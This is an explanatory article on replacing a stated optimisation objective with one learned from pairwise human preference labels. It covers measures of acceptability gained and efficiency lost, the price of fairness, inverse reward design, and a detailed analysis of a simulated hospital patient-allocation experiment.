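# Optimising a learned model of human preferences in place of the stated objective: acceptability gained and efficiency lost

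## What does it mean to optimise a learned preference model instead of the stated objective?

Optimisation is the search for the decision that minimises a stated quantity while obeying a set of rules. A delivery firm minimises distance, a heating controller minimises energy use, and a hospital network might minimise the total cost of moving patients to beds. Sometimes the people affected dislike the result, even though the calculation is correct. One response is to collect people's judgements about which decisions they find acceptable, fit a function to those judgements, and have the software minimise that function instead of the original quantity. This is meant to produce decisions that people accept more readily, but those decisions usually do worse on distance, energy or cost. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends heavily on how well the fitted function captures what people want.

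Masti, Basciani and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Optimality for Fair Digital Twins*, start from the standard form of such a problem. (A digital twin is a computer model that tracks a physical system and recommends actions for it; theirs allocates hospital patients in a simulated pandemic.) With J for the quantity to minimise, the form is:

minimise J(u, x) over u, subject to g(u, x) ≤ 0

Here u is the decision, for instance how many patients from each county go to each hospital. The context, x, is the set of conditions under which someone makes and judges the decision, such as the intensity of the pandemic. The function g represents the constraints, which in this example are that no hospital may exceed its capacity and every patient must get a place. The decisions that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set. J is the nominal objective, the stated, measurable quantity that the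 designers built the system to minimise.

### Why designers replace J

All of this assumes that somebody can write J down. That is easy for travel distance, but Masti and colleagues argue that an explicit formula for fairness, comfort or social acceptance is either unavailable or very hard to obtain. The common workaround is to invent one by hand. As an example, they describe a planning model for parks, trees and green walls whose makers hand-tuned the weights representing perceived social value. They object that two plans can score the same on such a formula even when people see them very differently.

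Bemporad and Piga (2019), in *Active preference learning based on radial basis functions*, list other cases. No formula captures whether a computer-generated painting is beautiful. Engineers often calibrate an industrial controller by trying different combinations of settings until the behaviour looks satisfactory. In problems with several goals, a designer may be able to measure each one separately (travel cost, waiting time, the load on each hospital) but have no principled way to combine them. *Global and Preference-based Optimization with Mixed Variables using Piecewise Affine Surrogates* (2023) likewise notes that fixing the weights in advance can be difficult, while picking the better of two outcomes can be much simpler.

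The approach relies on the fact that people who could not write down a formula for a fair allocation can often look at two allocations and point to the fairer one. Asking them to rate each allocation on an absolute scale would bring back the original difficulty, because a consistent scale is itself a kind of formula.

### From comparisons to an objective

The raw material is therefore a pile of preference labels, each recording which of two options an evaluator preferred. The most common way to turn them into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model. It assigns every option a utility U and assumes that

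P(evaluator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U_A − U_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in utility. When two options have equal utility, it gives 50%. A difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%. The model therefore predicts some inconsistent choices, mostly between options with similar utility. Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). Sports statisticians have long used it to rank players. It is now also the standard basis for a reward model, the learned objective that scores an AI model's outputs, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out.

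*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives a small worked example in which 100 people choose between each pair of three patients who need a kidney. Patient a beats b 63 times, a beats c 72 times, and b beats c 58 times. With the strength of a (the exponential of its utility) fixed at 1.00, the best-fitting strengths are 0.57 for b and 0.40 for c. Those values predict 64, 71 and 59 wins. The predictions are slightly off because two adjustable numbers have to fit three observed percentages.

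Only differences between utilities enter the formula, so adding 10 to every utility would leave every prediction unchanged. Freedman and colleagues surveyed 289 people online, who made 8,092 choices between imaginary patients. The favourite was a 30-year-old who seldom drank and had no other major illness, with a strength of 1.00. The runner-up was the same person with skin cancer in remission, at 0.24. Under the model, roughly 81 people in 100 would choose the first over the second. Freedman and colleagues point out that these strengths do not mean saving the first is four times as important. A utility gap in this model measures how reliably people choose one option over another, not how much they would give up to get it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, therefore advises against interpreting a reward model's raw score as an absolute utility.

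The model also assumes that the evaluators' preferences form a single order. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of utilities can reproduce their choices, as Fang and colleagues note. *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles* (2026) goes further and suggests that a set of preferences may have no scalar objective behind it, or several that the comparisons cannot distinguish. In such cases the fitted function is a modelling convenience, and treating it as a discovery about what people value would be a mistake.

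An optimiser has to search thousands or millions of decisions that nobody has looked at, so a table of utilities for options people have already compared is of little use to it. Designers therefore choose a function with adjustable parameters that computes a score from the features of a decision. A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the predicted probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. The resulting learned objective scores any decision, including those very different from anything the evaluators saw.

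Krupa, El Hasnaouy and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the MPC objective function from human preferences*, show the whole sequence for a controller. Their setting is model predictive control (MPC), in which a controller plans a short series of moves, carries out the first, and plans again. The steps are:

1. Generate trajectories, that is, records of how the system moved under various controllers.
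2. Have an evaluator compare pairs of them (in the experiments, a known formula plays this part).
3. Fit a function to the labels with the logistic formula, reversing the sign because a lower cost is better.
4. Give that function to the controller as its objective.

The physics of the system and the limits on its movements stay as they were. Masti and colleagues do the same for hospitals, though with a different fitting rule. Theirs penalises the function whenever the preferred option fails to score lower than its rival by a set margin, so it learns an ordering without estimating any probabilities. Writing f for the learned objective, the new problem is:

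minimise f(u, x) over u, subject to g(u, x) ≤ 0

Only the first half has changed. A hospital with 200 beds still cannot take 201 patients, however much the evaluators might like the plan.

### Measuring the gain and the loss

Evaluating the replacement requires a measure of acceptability that is separate from the learned objective, f. The unacceptability score, R, measures how objectionable an evaluator finds a decision, with lower values better. In simulations, a known formula stands in for the evaluator, so an experimenter can compute R exactly. The function f is estimated from a limited number of labels and may estimate R inaccurately for some decisions.

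Masti and colleagues compare the two solutions, the one that minimises J (the nominal solution) and the one that minimises f (the learned solution), with two differences:

ΔR = R(nominal solution) − R(learned solution)

ΔJ = J(learned solution) − J(nominal solution)

The two lines subtract in opposite orders, so a positive ΔR is an acceptability gain and a positive ΔJ is an efficiency loss. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis express the loss as a share of the fully efficient result, which makes problems of different sizes comparable.

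An evaluator who cares about both quantities can also use the composite score, J + R in common units. Lower values are again better, and the score falls exactly when ΔR is larger than ΔJ.

In this invented example, a planner has four feasible options. Option A has the lowest J and is the nominal solution. Each other row shows what happens if the planner optimises the learned objective and selects that option instead.

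| Option | J | R | ΔR | ΔJ | Composite score (J + R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 140 |
| B | 108 | 20 | 20 | 8 | 128 |
| C | 125 | 12 | 28 | 25 | 137 |
| D | 130 | 22 | 18 | 30 | 152 |

B has the best composite score. It halves R for an 8% rise in J. C is the most acceptable of the four, but moving from B to C raises J by another 17 units and lowers R by only another 8. D is more acceptable than A but has the worst composite score, and no evaluator who cares about J and R would choose it over B, which is better on both.

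The option a learned objective should select depends on what the evaluators were judging. If they judged only acceptability, a perfectly fitted model ranks the options by R, and the planner picks C. If they also weighed cost, the model ranks the options by the composite score, and the planner picks B. Masti and colleagues' simulated evaluator weighs both, because they reason that users also value nominal performance.

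The composite column also depends on a chosen conversion rate of one unit of R for one unit of J. With a weight of one third on R, A wins, with about 113 against 115 for B. With a weight of three, C wins, with 161 against 168 for B. B is best only when the weight on R is between 0.4 and about 2.1. The experimenter can set this weight in a simulation, but with real people it has to come from another source, because Bradley–Terry utilities fitted to judgements of acceptability alone do not contain it.

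The two differences do not carry the same information. ΔJ cannot be negative when a solver finds the exact optimum of both problems over the same feasible set. The proof takes three steps:

1. The nominal solution minimises J, so its J is no higher than that of any other feasible decision.
2. The learned solution is a feasible decision, because the constraints did not change.
3. Hence J(nominal solution) ≤ J(learned solution), and ΔJ ≥ 0.

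The argument requires an exact solution only to the nominal problem; the learned solution just has to be feasible. The definitions therefore guarantee some loss of efficiency unless the learned solution also minimises J, so the only new information in an experiment's efficiency result is the size of the loss. Freedman and colleagues deliberately make the learned solution minimise J as well. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then adds a constraint that keeps the number at least that high, and only then uses the survey scores to choose among the remaining matchings. In any one round of matching, J (here, the number of patients left without a transplant) cannot get worse.

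Outside these conditions, small negative values of ΔJ can occur. Krupa and colleagues ran 200 simulations with a controller that had the true cost function and 200 with one that had learned its objective from 1,000 comparisons. As expected, the learned controller's average cost was higher, by 1.3%. But its worst run had a cost of 4.404, against 4.426 for the true-cost controller's worst run (in units of the true-cost controller's average). This can happen because each controller replans at every step over a limited horizon, while the evaluation adds up the cost of 30 steps, so neither controller minimises exactly the cost being evaluated.

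Unlike ΔJ, ΔR can be negative. If D's unacceptability had been 45 instead of 22, its ΔR would have been −5, and the plan would have been 30 units worse on J as well as less acceptable. If the solver has found the optimum of the learned objective, a negative ΔR means that this objective misrepresents the evaluator's preferences in a way that affects which decision is chosen. An objective that ranked every feasible decision exactly as the composite score does would give a solution whose composite score is no higher than that of the nominal solution. This is equivalent to ΔR ≥ ΔJ, and ΔJ is at least zero. An objective that fitted R alone perfectly would also give a ΔR of at least zero.

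Errors of this kind are a particular hazard because of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A learned objective measures acceptability, and the designer has made it a target. A search for its lowest value will favour decisions that it wrongly scores as acceptable as well as decisions that really are acceptable.

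## Is the lost efficiency a fair price, a waste or a correction?

A positive ΔJ means that the learned solution has a higher cost than the nominal one, but it does not show whether the extra cost was justified. A planner can go wrong either by missing a lower-cost decision that people would have found just as acceptable, or by finding the lowest-cost way to reach a level of acceptability that the evaluator would not have chosen at that cost.

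### Waste and regret

One decision dominates another if it is no worse on either J or R and better on at least one of them. The efficient frontier consists of the decisions that no feasible alternative dominates. In the earlier example, A, B and C are on the frontier, but D is not, because B is better on both J and R.

Two quantities keep the faults apart:

waste = J of the chosen decision − the lowest J among feasible decisions that are at least as acceptable

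regret = composite score of the chosen decision − the lowest composite score among feasible decisions

| Option | J | R | Waste | Regret (weight ⅓ on R) | Regret (weight 1) | Regret (weight 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 59 |
| B | 108 | 20 | 0 | 1.3 | 0 | 7 |
| C | 125 | 12 | 0 | 15.7 | 9 | 0 |
| D | 130 | 22 | 22 | 24 | 24 | 35 |

B is at least as acceptable as D and has a J of 108, so 22 of the 30 units of efficiency that D loses are wasted. Any planner would have had to give up the other 8 to bring R down to 22 or below.

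Waste depends only on J and on how the options rank by acceptability, so a planner can check for it without knowing how much J a unit of R is worth. The planner only needs to show evaluators the chosen plan next to one that does better on J and ask whether the alternative is at least as acceptable. Regret also depends on the weight given to R, so C's regret falls from 15.7 to zero as that weight rises from one third to three. But regret can never be lower than waste, because switching to the plan that does better on J eliminates all the waste without reducing acceptability.

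(Zero waste does not quite guarantee a place on the frontier. A fifth option with a J of 108 and an R of 30 would waste no J, yet B would dominate it. Regret would register the difference.)

C shows why it matters which comparison an experimenter reports. Masti and colleagues record a win whenever the learned solution has a strictly lower composite score than the nominal solution, so B and C would both count as wins. A win establishes only that the learned solution's regret is below the nominal solution's, which here is 12. A count of wins would not reveal that C's regret is 9.

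The excess loss of efficiency at C is easy to miss because the average exchange rate looks good. Going from A to C loses 25 units of J and gains 28 units of acceptability, a loss of about 0.9 units of J per unit of acceptability. An evaluator with a weight of one would accept a loss of up to 1. But the rate is only 0.4 from A to B and about 2.1 from B to C, so the evaluator would have stopped at B.

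Masti and colleagues describe one of their learned trade-offs as "less calibrated" but give no formula for this. A trade-off can be defined as miscalibrated when its exchange rate, measured on the last step taken, differs from the rate the evaluator would accept in that context. The error can go in either direction. For an evaluator with a weight of three, B is miscalibrated because it stops short of an improvement she would have considered well worth the loss. If the acceptable rate is 0.3 at the peak of a pandemic and 2.5 in a quiet month, a planner that always chooses B is miscalibrated in both.

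Economists make a similar distinction when they study firms. Grifell-Tatjé and Lovell (2004), in *FARRELL's technical efficiency measurement*, credit Michael Farrell with a method, published in 1957, that measures technical efficiency (avoiding wasted resources) and allocative efficiency (using the right mix of resources, given their prices) and combines the two. Here, the evaluator's exchange rate takes the place of prices. Aparicio (2013) adds that economists in this tradition measure the distance to the frontier first, because judging the mix presumes that the firm is already on the frontier. The same order makes sense for ΔJ, subtracting the waste before asking whether the remaining loss was a reasonable trade for the acceptability gained.

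Training on preferences can easily miss the frontier. In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) built a toy problem with two known reward formulas, generated preference labels from them, and trained policies (rules for choosing an action) on different versions of the labels. Policies trained on one reward's labels ignored the other reward. Others were trained only on pairs where both rewards agreed, so they learned nothing about conflicts. Labels from a weighted sum of the rewards tied the policy to that one weighting. All of these policies missed large parts of the frontier, while a program that maximised one reward and kept the other above a set minimum came close to it. That program had the advantage of using the formulas directly, but Agnihotri and colleagues also came close with an algorithm they designed to learn from labels under similar minimums.

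Regret counts every extra unit of J as a real loss, and even waste matters only if J measures something worth saving. Masti and colleagues' paper has traces of all three views on whether extra J is a real loss. It calls the original objective "biased", attributes human judgements to bounded rationality (the rules of thumb people rely on when they lack complete information), and scores its results by adding J to R, which treats both as worth having.

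### The loss as a correction

On this view, J was an incomplete statement of what people wanted, and the learned objective supplies part of what was missing. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, ask whether several standard, "obvious" objectives are the right ones. Maximising the years of life gained from donated organs takes no account of what happens to patients whose age or physiology makes them poor prospects, though the objective is hard to argue against. Minimising the total cost of flight delays takes no account of how much any single airline bears. They observe that people often design objectives ad hoc, even though every later step depends on them.

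*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the most developed version of the argument. In its example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only those terrains. The robot then meets lava, which her reward function (an objective to maximise) doesn't cover, and drives straight through it. The paper proposes that the robot should treat the reward Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants, interpreted in light of the situations she had in mind.

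They turn this into a probability. A reward is a list of weights w, one for each feature of a route, such as its length or the number of grass squares. If w* is the list Alice really wants, the chance that she writes down a particular list w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, training maps) ∝ exp(β · w*ᵀφ̃)

where φ̃ stands for the average features of the routes a robot takes on the training maps when it follows w̃, and β for how good Alice is at designing rewards. In words, Alice tends to write rewards that produce good behaviour on the maps she considered. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate for w*.

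The training maps contain no lava, so a candidate objective that ignores lava and one that penalises it by 100 points a square give every route on those maps the same value. Under the formula, what Alice wrote is therefore equally good evidence for both. A robot that reasons this way has no grounds for assuming that lava is harmless just because Alice wrote no penalty for it. It can then plan cautiously by choosing the route whose worst score across the plausible candidates is highest.

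Suppose each step subtracts one point, the direct route takes 6 steps and crosses 2 squares of lava, and a detour takes 10 steps. Under the reward Alice wrote, the detour scores 4 points lower. With a penalty of 100 points per lava square, the direct route scores −206 and the detour −10. The cautious robot takes the detour, which counts as an efficiency loss of 4 points under the written reward. Alice would still have liked a shorter safe route, but she would not say the robot had become less efficient at the job she gave it.

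Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on simulated grids. In the harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each square instead of a terrain label, and the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. Lava made up 5% of the test maps. A robot that took the written reward literally drove into the lava more often than one that used their method. Both did worse when the designer had scored terrain through a classifier. The literal robot did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. The robot using their method had a harder inference to make, because it had to work from terrain the classifier had already sorted to find a reward that matched the intended behaviour and work out how uncertain that reward was.

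In a hospital network, the planners who chose travel cost as J had ordinary months in mind, when minimising it gave plans that everybody could accept. J is therefore good evidence about what they wanted in those conditions but weak evidence about what they would want in a pandemic. Preference labels are further evidence about the same hidden objective, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list answers to comparison questions among the human behaviours that researchers already use as such evidence. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea by letting designers write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combining the rewards as separate observations of the hidden objective. A hospital network could write one objective for a quiet month and another for a surge, and combine them in the same way.

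However, the argument supports departing from J only in conditions that the designers did not consider, and it counts against doing so in conditions that they did. It also assumes, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) puts it, that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, which may be untrue of a committee. Caution can also waste efficiency. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would steer around an unexpected pot of gold.

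### The loss as the cost of a mistake

If J and the preference labels are both imperfect evidence, the labels may be the worse of the two. Anyone who has the data can recompute total travel time and get the same answer. Evaluators judge a plan by how it looks before anyone has lived with it, and some consequences are much easier to see than others. Suppose one plan fills a single hospital to the limit, while another spreads patients evenly but adds eight minutes to each of 2,000 ambulance journeys. The full hospital is easy to notice, but the extra journey time is not, because it totals more than 260 hours without any single delay being long enough to seem unfair. If evaluators prefer the second plan for this reason and patients do worse under it, ΔJ measures part of the harm, while ΔR measures how strongly evaluators approved of the worse plan.

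More labels will not help if everyone makes the same mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they model Alice's errors as simple and independent, and they leave systematic biases for future work. Likewise, if the evaluators all undervalue journey time, a model trained on 10,000 of their comparisons will reproduce that bias more precisely than one trained on 1,000.

How far J should serve as the standard depends on what it measures. The kidney exchange program of Freedman and colleagues uses survey scores only to choose among matchings with the maximum number of transplants. Giving J priority makes sense there, because J counts the people who receive a kidney. Travel distance is a weaker standard, because it matters only insofar as it affects health, cost or convenience.

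The evaluators may know about J and prefer the costlier plan anyway. Masti and colleagues assume that users can see the nominal cost of each option before they choose. A choice made with that information is harder to dismiss as an oversight, although a person can read a cost figure without understanding what it means for patients.

### The loss as a price

It is also possible that nobody has made a mistake. Low cost and fair treatment may both be worth having, and a plan with more of one may have to offer less of the other. US authorities, for example, deliberately gave up efficiency when bad weather forced them to reallocate take-off and landing slots. According to a 2012 paper by Bertsimas and colleagues, their practice at the time ignored delay costs and aimed at an allocation that the airlines would regard as fair.

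The same three researchers had defined the price of fairness in their 2011 paper of that name, for problems in which a planner divides resources among several parties and each party gets some utility from its share:

price of fairness = (highest possible total utility − total utility of the fair solution) / highest possible total utility

The definition needs a rule for what counts as fair. One widely used rule, proportional fairness, selects the allocation with the largest product of utilities. Switching from it to any other feasible allocation changes the individual utilities by percentages that add up to zero or less.

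Suppose two counties share a set of hospital services, and either could get at most 70 units of benefit. Each unit that goes to the first county reduces the second's benefit by 5/7 of a unit. The total is highest, at 90, when the first county gets 70 and the second gets 20. A fairness rule that maximises the product of the two benefits gives them 49 and 35, for a total of 84. The first county loses 21 units and the second gains 15, so the total falls by 6/90, or about 6.7%. This percentage loss is called the price of fairness. Max-min fairness, a stricter rule, raises the worse-off county's benefit as far as possible. Here it gives both counties about 40.8 units, and the price of fairness is about 9.3%.

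The example is very nearly the worst case for proportional fairness. The 2011 paper showed that the efficiency loss cannot exceed 8.6% for two parties with equal maximum utilities. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) lowers this bound to 6.7% and proves that some problems reach it. Both results assume that any blend of two feasible allocations is also feasible. The bound is higher when there are more parties or when their maximum utilities differ widely. It is highest when one party could gain a great deal and all the others very little. In that situation, if there are many parties, nearly all the efficiency can be lost.

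These results cover fair solutions that an exact formula picks out. All of those solutions lie on the frontier, so none of their loss is waste. Optimising a learned objective is not guaranteed to give a solution on the frontier, so only the part of ΔJ that remains after subtracting waste can be a price in this sense.

Someone still has to decide how much efficiency to give up. Bertsimas and colleagues reduce the decision to a single number, α, that measures the planner's aversion to inequality. The planner maximises the sum of u^(1−α)/(1−α) over the parties' utilities u. Setting α to zero gives the highest total, values near 1 give proportional fairness, and very large values give max-min fairness. In the two-county example, the three totals are 90, 84 and about 81.7.

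They recommend choosing α once and applying it to every case, arguing that airlines with competing interests are unlikely to accept a balance that changes with each problem. This is a real objection to fitting the exchange rate to the context. A fixed rate is easier to defend to those who lose by it, even though a rate that follows people's judgements closely may be better calibrated in each case.

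### Telling them apart

People who hold these three views can agree about which plan is best and still disagree about what the designers should do. If the loss is a correction, the designers should amend J. If it reflects a mistake, they should give the labels less weight. If it is a price, they should leave J unchanged and have someone with the authority decide how much efficiency to give up for a given gain in acceptability.

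Suppose a hospital network moves from plan A to plan B and gives up 8 units of J. The most direct way to test whether the evaluators were mistaken in preferring B is to ask them again after showing them each plan's cost, its journey times and the patient outcomes doctors expect. If they switch to A, their original judgements were probably a mistake. If they still choose B, a mistake is a much less convincing explanation.

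Later outcomes also help to classify the loss. Suppose that patients travel further under B but fewer of them die, and the reason for minimising travel was to save lives. Then J was a poor measure of what it was meant to achieve, and the loss looks like a correction. It looks more like a price if the longer journeys prove as burdensome as J implied and well-informed evaluators still accept them for the sake of a fairer distribution. If deaths rise and the evaluators regret their choice once they are told, the loss was a waste.

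When shown the case, the designers may recognise something they would have written into J had they thought of it, which would be evidence of a correction. A correction should also involve little or no loss in the conditions they planned for and larger losses in unfamiliar ones. A fair price can appear in either, because efficiency and fairness can conflict even in ordinary conditions.

None of these tests is decisive. Somebody has to choose which outcomes to record, and the list can leave out things that matter, just as J can. Fairness may have value that no health statistic would capture, so a lack of measurable benefit would not prove the evaluators wrong. A single ΔJ may also be part correction and part price.

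A simulation cannot settle this question. When a formula stands in for the evaluator, there are no patients whose recovery could show whether J or R was the better guide, and no evaluator who could learn more and reconsider. By scoring decisions on J + R, the experimenter has already assumed that the loss is a price and fixed the exchange rate between J and R. Under that assumption, a simulation can measure waste and regret exactly, which is seldom possible with real people.

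## What did the hospital allocation experiment find?

In Masti and colleagues' hospital experiment, the learned objective almost always beat the nominal objective on the composite score when it had enough training labels and most of them were correct. Its plans were more acceptable to a simulated evaluator but cost more than the nominal plan. When the labels were few and some were wrong, the extra cost was higher and varied more between contexts. These results come from the revised version of the paper, dated 9 December 2025.

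### The allocation problem

The problem comes from *COVID-19 Facility Capacity Optimization*, a beginner-level exercise by Gurobi, a company that sells optimisation software. Nine counties have COVID-19 patients who need treatment, and 23 facilities can take them. Some are existing hospitals, and the others are temporary sites that stay closed unless the planner pays to open them.

A plan consists of 216 numbers. Of these, 207 (9 × 23) state how many patients each county sends to each facility. The other nine are switches, one for each temporary site, with 1 for open and 0 for closed. The nominal objective is

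J = Σ d_cf · x_cf + Σ K_f · y_f

Here x_cf is the number of patients who go from county c to facility f, and d_cf is the cost of sending each one, which is proportional to distance. y_f indicates whether site f is open, and K_f is the fee for opening it. A site that costs 600 to open and saves 12 in travel per patient is worth opening only if it takes more than 50 patients. The solver must place every patient, stay within each facility's capacity and send nobody to a closed site.

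J has no term for how full a hospital gets or how unevenly the long journeys are spread across the counties. The solver therefore returns the plan with the lowest J even if that plan fills one hospital completely and leaves another half empty.

### A formula in place of the evaluator

To learn a different objective, Masti and colleagues needed plans to compare, and solving the original problem gives only one. So they pushed the solver off its optimum on purpose. They drew a random reference plan from around the nominal solution, then minimised

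J + λ × (squared distance from the reference plan)

Increasing λ moves the result from the cheapest plan towards the reference. Repeating this with new references produced plans that all obeyed the constraints but cost more than necessary, each in a different way. One might favour particular hospitals, while another might spread the load.

No person looked at these plans. A program reduced each one to five normalised features:

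1. the number of patients at the first existing hospital
2. the number at the last facility on the list
3. the number at all the temporary sites together
4. the largest number that any one county sends to any one facility
5. the total number of patients served

It then computed the unacceptability score from the features, v₁ to v₅, with the Rosenbrock function:

R = Σ [100(v_{k+1} − v_k²)² + (1 − v_k)²], summed over k = 1 to 4

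Engineers often use this function to test optimisation software because its lowest point lies in a narrow, curved valley that is hard to follow. Masti and colleagues chose it to imitate complicated preferences, in which more of something can be better up to a point and worse beyond it.

The context is a single number, x₀, between 0 and 1. The program subtracts 0.1 × x₀ from every feature before it computes R, so that the same plan can look better or worse as conditions change. Some invented plans, in which all five features have the same value, show the effect:

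| Value of all five features | R in context 0 | R in context 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 9.7 |
| 0.5 | 26.0 | 24.5 |
| 0.9 | 3.3 | 10.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.3 |

R rises and then falls as the features increase. The change of context makes three of the plans less acceptable and one slightly more acceptable.

The formula has little to do with fairness as most people would understand it. In context 0, R reaches zero only when all five features equal 1. If 1 stands for a high value of each feature, the ideal plan loads the first hospital, the last facility and the temporary sites heavily, and sends one large block of patients from a single county to a single facility. None of the features compares one county's journeys with another's. The total number of patients served is the same for every plan unless the normalisation introduces a difference, because the constraints require every plan to serve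 everybody. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can learn an awkward hidden preference from comparisons, and provides no evidence about which allocations people find fair.

Masti and colleagues give pandemic intensity as an example of what the context x₀ might represent, but in their description x₀ affects only how the evaluator judges a plan. The numbers of patients and beds stay the same. The nominal plan is therefore the same in every context, and any change in ΔJ between contexts comes entirely from the plan that the learned objective selects.

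Finally, the program compared plans in pairs and labelled the one with the lower composite score, J + R, as preferred. It used only a random subset of the possible pairs to simulate a shortage of judgements, and swapped the labels on a chosen share of those pairs to simulate mistakes.

### Training the new objective

A neural network (a function with many adjustable parameters) then had to find an objective f that ordered the plans in the same way. For each pair, with A the preferred plan, training tries to reduce the hinge ranking loss:

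loss = max(0, f(A) − f(B) + δ)

A's score should be below B's by at least δ, a positive margin. Suppose δ is 1 and B scores 5. If A scores 3, the loss is zero, and this comparison doesn't change the model. If A scores 4.5, its score is lower than B's but by less than the margin, and the loss is 0.5. If A scores 6, the order is wrong and the loss is 2. Without the margin, training could bring the loss to zero by giving every plan the same score.

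The network is "Siamese", meaning that training runs two copies of it with the same parameters, one for each plan in the pair. A plan therefore gets the same score on either side of a comparison.

An unrestricted network could fit the labels with a function so irregular that no solver could reliably find its minimum. Masti and colleagues avoid this by having the network produce the coefficients of a simpler function. It takes in the context and returns a matrix H and a list of weights q for the objective

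f(u, x₀) = ½ uᵀH(x₀)u + q(x₀)ᵀu

where u is the list of 216 numbers that make up a plan. The weights q put a fixed cost on each unit of each entry. H adds costs that depend on squares and products of entries, so that sending a fiftieth patient to a hospital can cost more than sending the first.

The network builds H by multiplying another matrix, S, by its own transpose. This guarantees that f is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or stays flat in every direction. For a given set of open sites, any plan that no small change can improve is therefore the best one. Standard software can also handle the open-or-closed decisions when the objective is a convex quadratic. Masti and colleagues considered networks that learn more general convex functions but rejected them because few efficient and reliable solvers can combine such functions with yes-or-no decisions.

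Because f is a convex quadratic, it cannot match the evaluator exactly. The Rosenbrock function contains fourth powers and has a curved valley, whereas a convex quadratic is shaped like a bowl or trough. Even with unlimited perfect labels, f would only be an approximation fitted to the region where the sampled plans lay.

For 216 variables, the network would have to output 46,872 numbers (216² for S and 216 for q). To reduce this, Masti and colleagues used principal component analysis, a standard way to compress data that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. They described each sampled plan by 30 coordinates instead of 216, which cuts the output to 930 numbers. Since H is symmetric, these determine 495 distinct coefficients. That is still more than the 448 labels in the smallest training set, and the coefficients can also change with the context.

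After training, they converted the quadratic back to the original 216 variables and gave it to the solver with the constraints unchanged.

### How often the learned objective won

They solved the new problem in 52 evenly spaced contexts and counted the wins, the contexts in which the new plan's composite score was lower than the nominal plan's (in other words, ΔR exceeded ΔJ). The experimenters repeated the whole procedure with seven random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run) and averaged the wins:

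| Training pairs | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 448 | 48.4 | 50.6 | 44.9 | 18.7 |
| 896 | 51.1 | 51.4 | 47.4 | 39.6 |
| 1,344 | 52 | 52 | 41.4 | 47.1 |

With up to 10% of the labels flipped, the learned objective beat J in at least 93% of contexts, even with the smallest training set. With 1,344 pairs, it beat J in every context. It did worst with few pairs and many errors, beating J in only 36% of contexts, so the hospital network would usually have done at least as well by keeping J.

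Masti and colleagues conclude that performance degrades only when a large fraction of the labels is wrong, and that the gains come from the labels, not from a side effect of the fitting. The drop from 48.4 wins to 18.7 supports this, because corrupting the labels would have mattered much less if the method won only because almost any smooth quadratic beats the nominal plan.

The rest of the table is less orderly. At 448 and 896 pairs, flipping 10% of the labels slightly increased the number of wins. With 20% flipped, the objective learned from the largest training set did worse than those learned from the two smaller ones. With 1,344 pairs, the learned objective did better at 30% flipped than at 20%. Nothing in the method explains why more errors would help, so chance is the most likely explanation.

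With only seven seeds, chance can have a large effect on the results. Each cell summarises 364 comparisons (7 × 52), but a single trained network supplies the objective for all 52 contexts in its run. One badly trained network can therefore lose 52 comparisons at once and lower the average by 7.4 wins. At 1,344 pairs, the gap between 20% and 30% flipped is 40 comparisons, so one unlucky run could account for all of it. One run cannot explain the collapse at 448 pairs with 30% flipped, where 233 comparisons failed, because that many failures must involve at least five of the seven networks. The table gives averages without any measure of spread, so readers cannot check how much a single run affected the cells between these two cases.

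The nominal plan is also easy to beat, because it ignores R, which the evaluator counts in full. Masti and colleagues do not compare the learned objective with a simpler method that also has access to the evaluator's preferences, such as choosing the best plan from the sample. The count of wins does not show how large they were, since an improvement of 0.01 counts the same as an improvement of 100.

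### How the gain and the loss changed with context

Masti and colleagues plotted ΔR and ΔJ against the context for two of the twelve settings, with a band of one standard deviation across seeds around each curve.

The first plot shows results for the smallest training set, 448 pairs, with 10% of the labels flipped. The acceptability gain is sizeable over a broad range of contexts and highest near the middle, but the bands are wide and ΔR occasionally changes sign near a context of 0.6. The efficiency loss rises with the context and has a pronounced hump. To Masti and colleagues, this suggests that when supervision is weak and noisy, optimising the learned objective trades efficiency for acceptability in a "less calibrated" way.

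In the second plot, the training set has 1,344 pairs and no flipped labels. ΔR stays above zero throughout, with narrower bands than in the first plot. The ΔJ curve is smoother and lower than in the first plot but still positive. The paper describes the acceptability gains in the two settings as comparable, so the better-trained objective achieved about the same improvement with a smaller loss of efficiency.

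The table suggests that the sign reversals were rare. A plan with a negative ΔR cannot win, because ΔJ is never negative when the solver finds the true nominal optimum. With 448 pairs and 10% flipped, the learned objective failed to win only 10 of the 364 comparisons. If the plot and the table come from the same runs, at most those 10 plans were less acceptable than the nominal one. These cases matter more than their number implies, because the evaluator would have got a less efficient plan and liked it less, with no sign of this in the learned objective's score.

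The width of the bands also matters in practice, because a hospital system would train one network and rely on its decisions, not on an average over several. Wide bands mean that two networks trained on the same amount of data and with the same error rate can make noticeably different trades in the same context.

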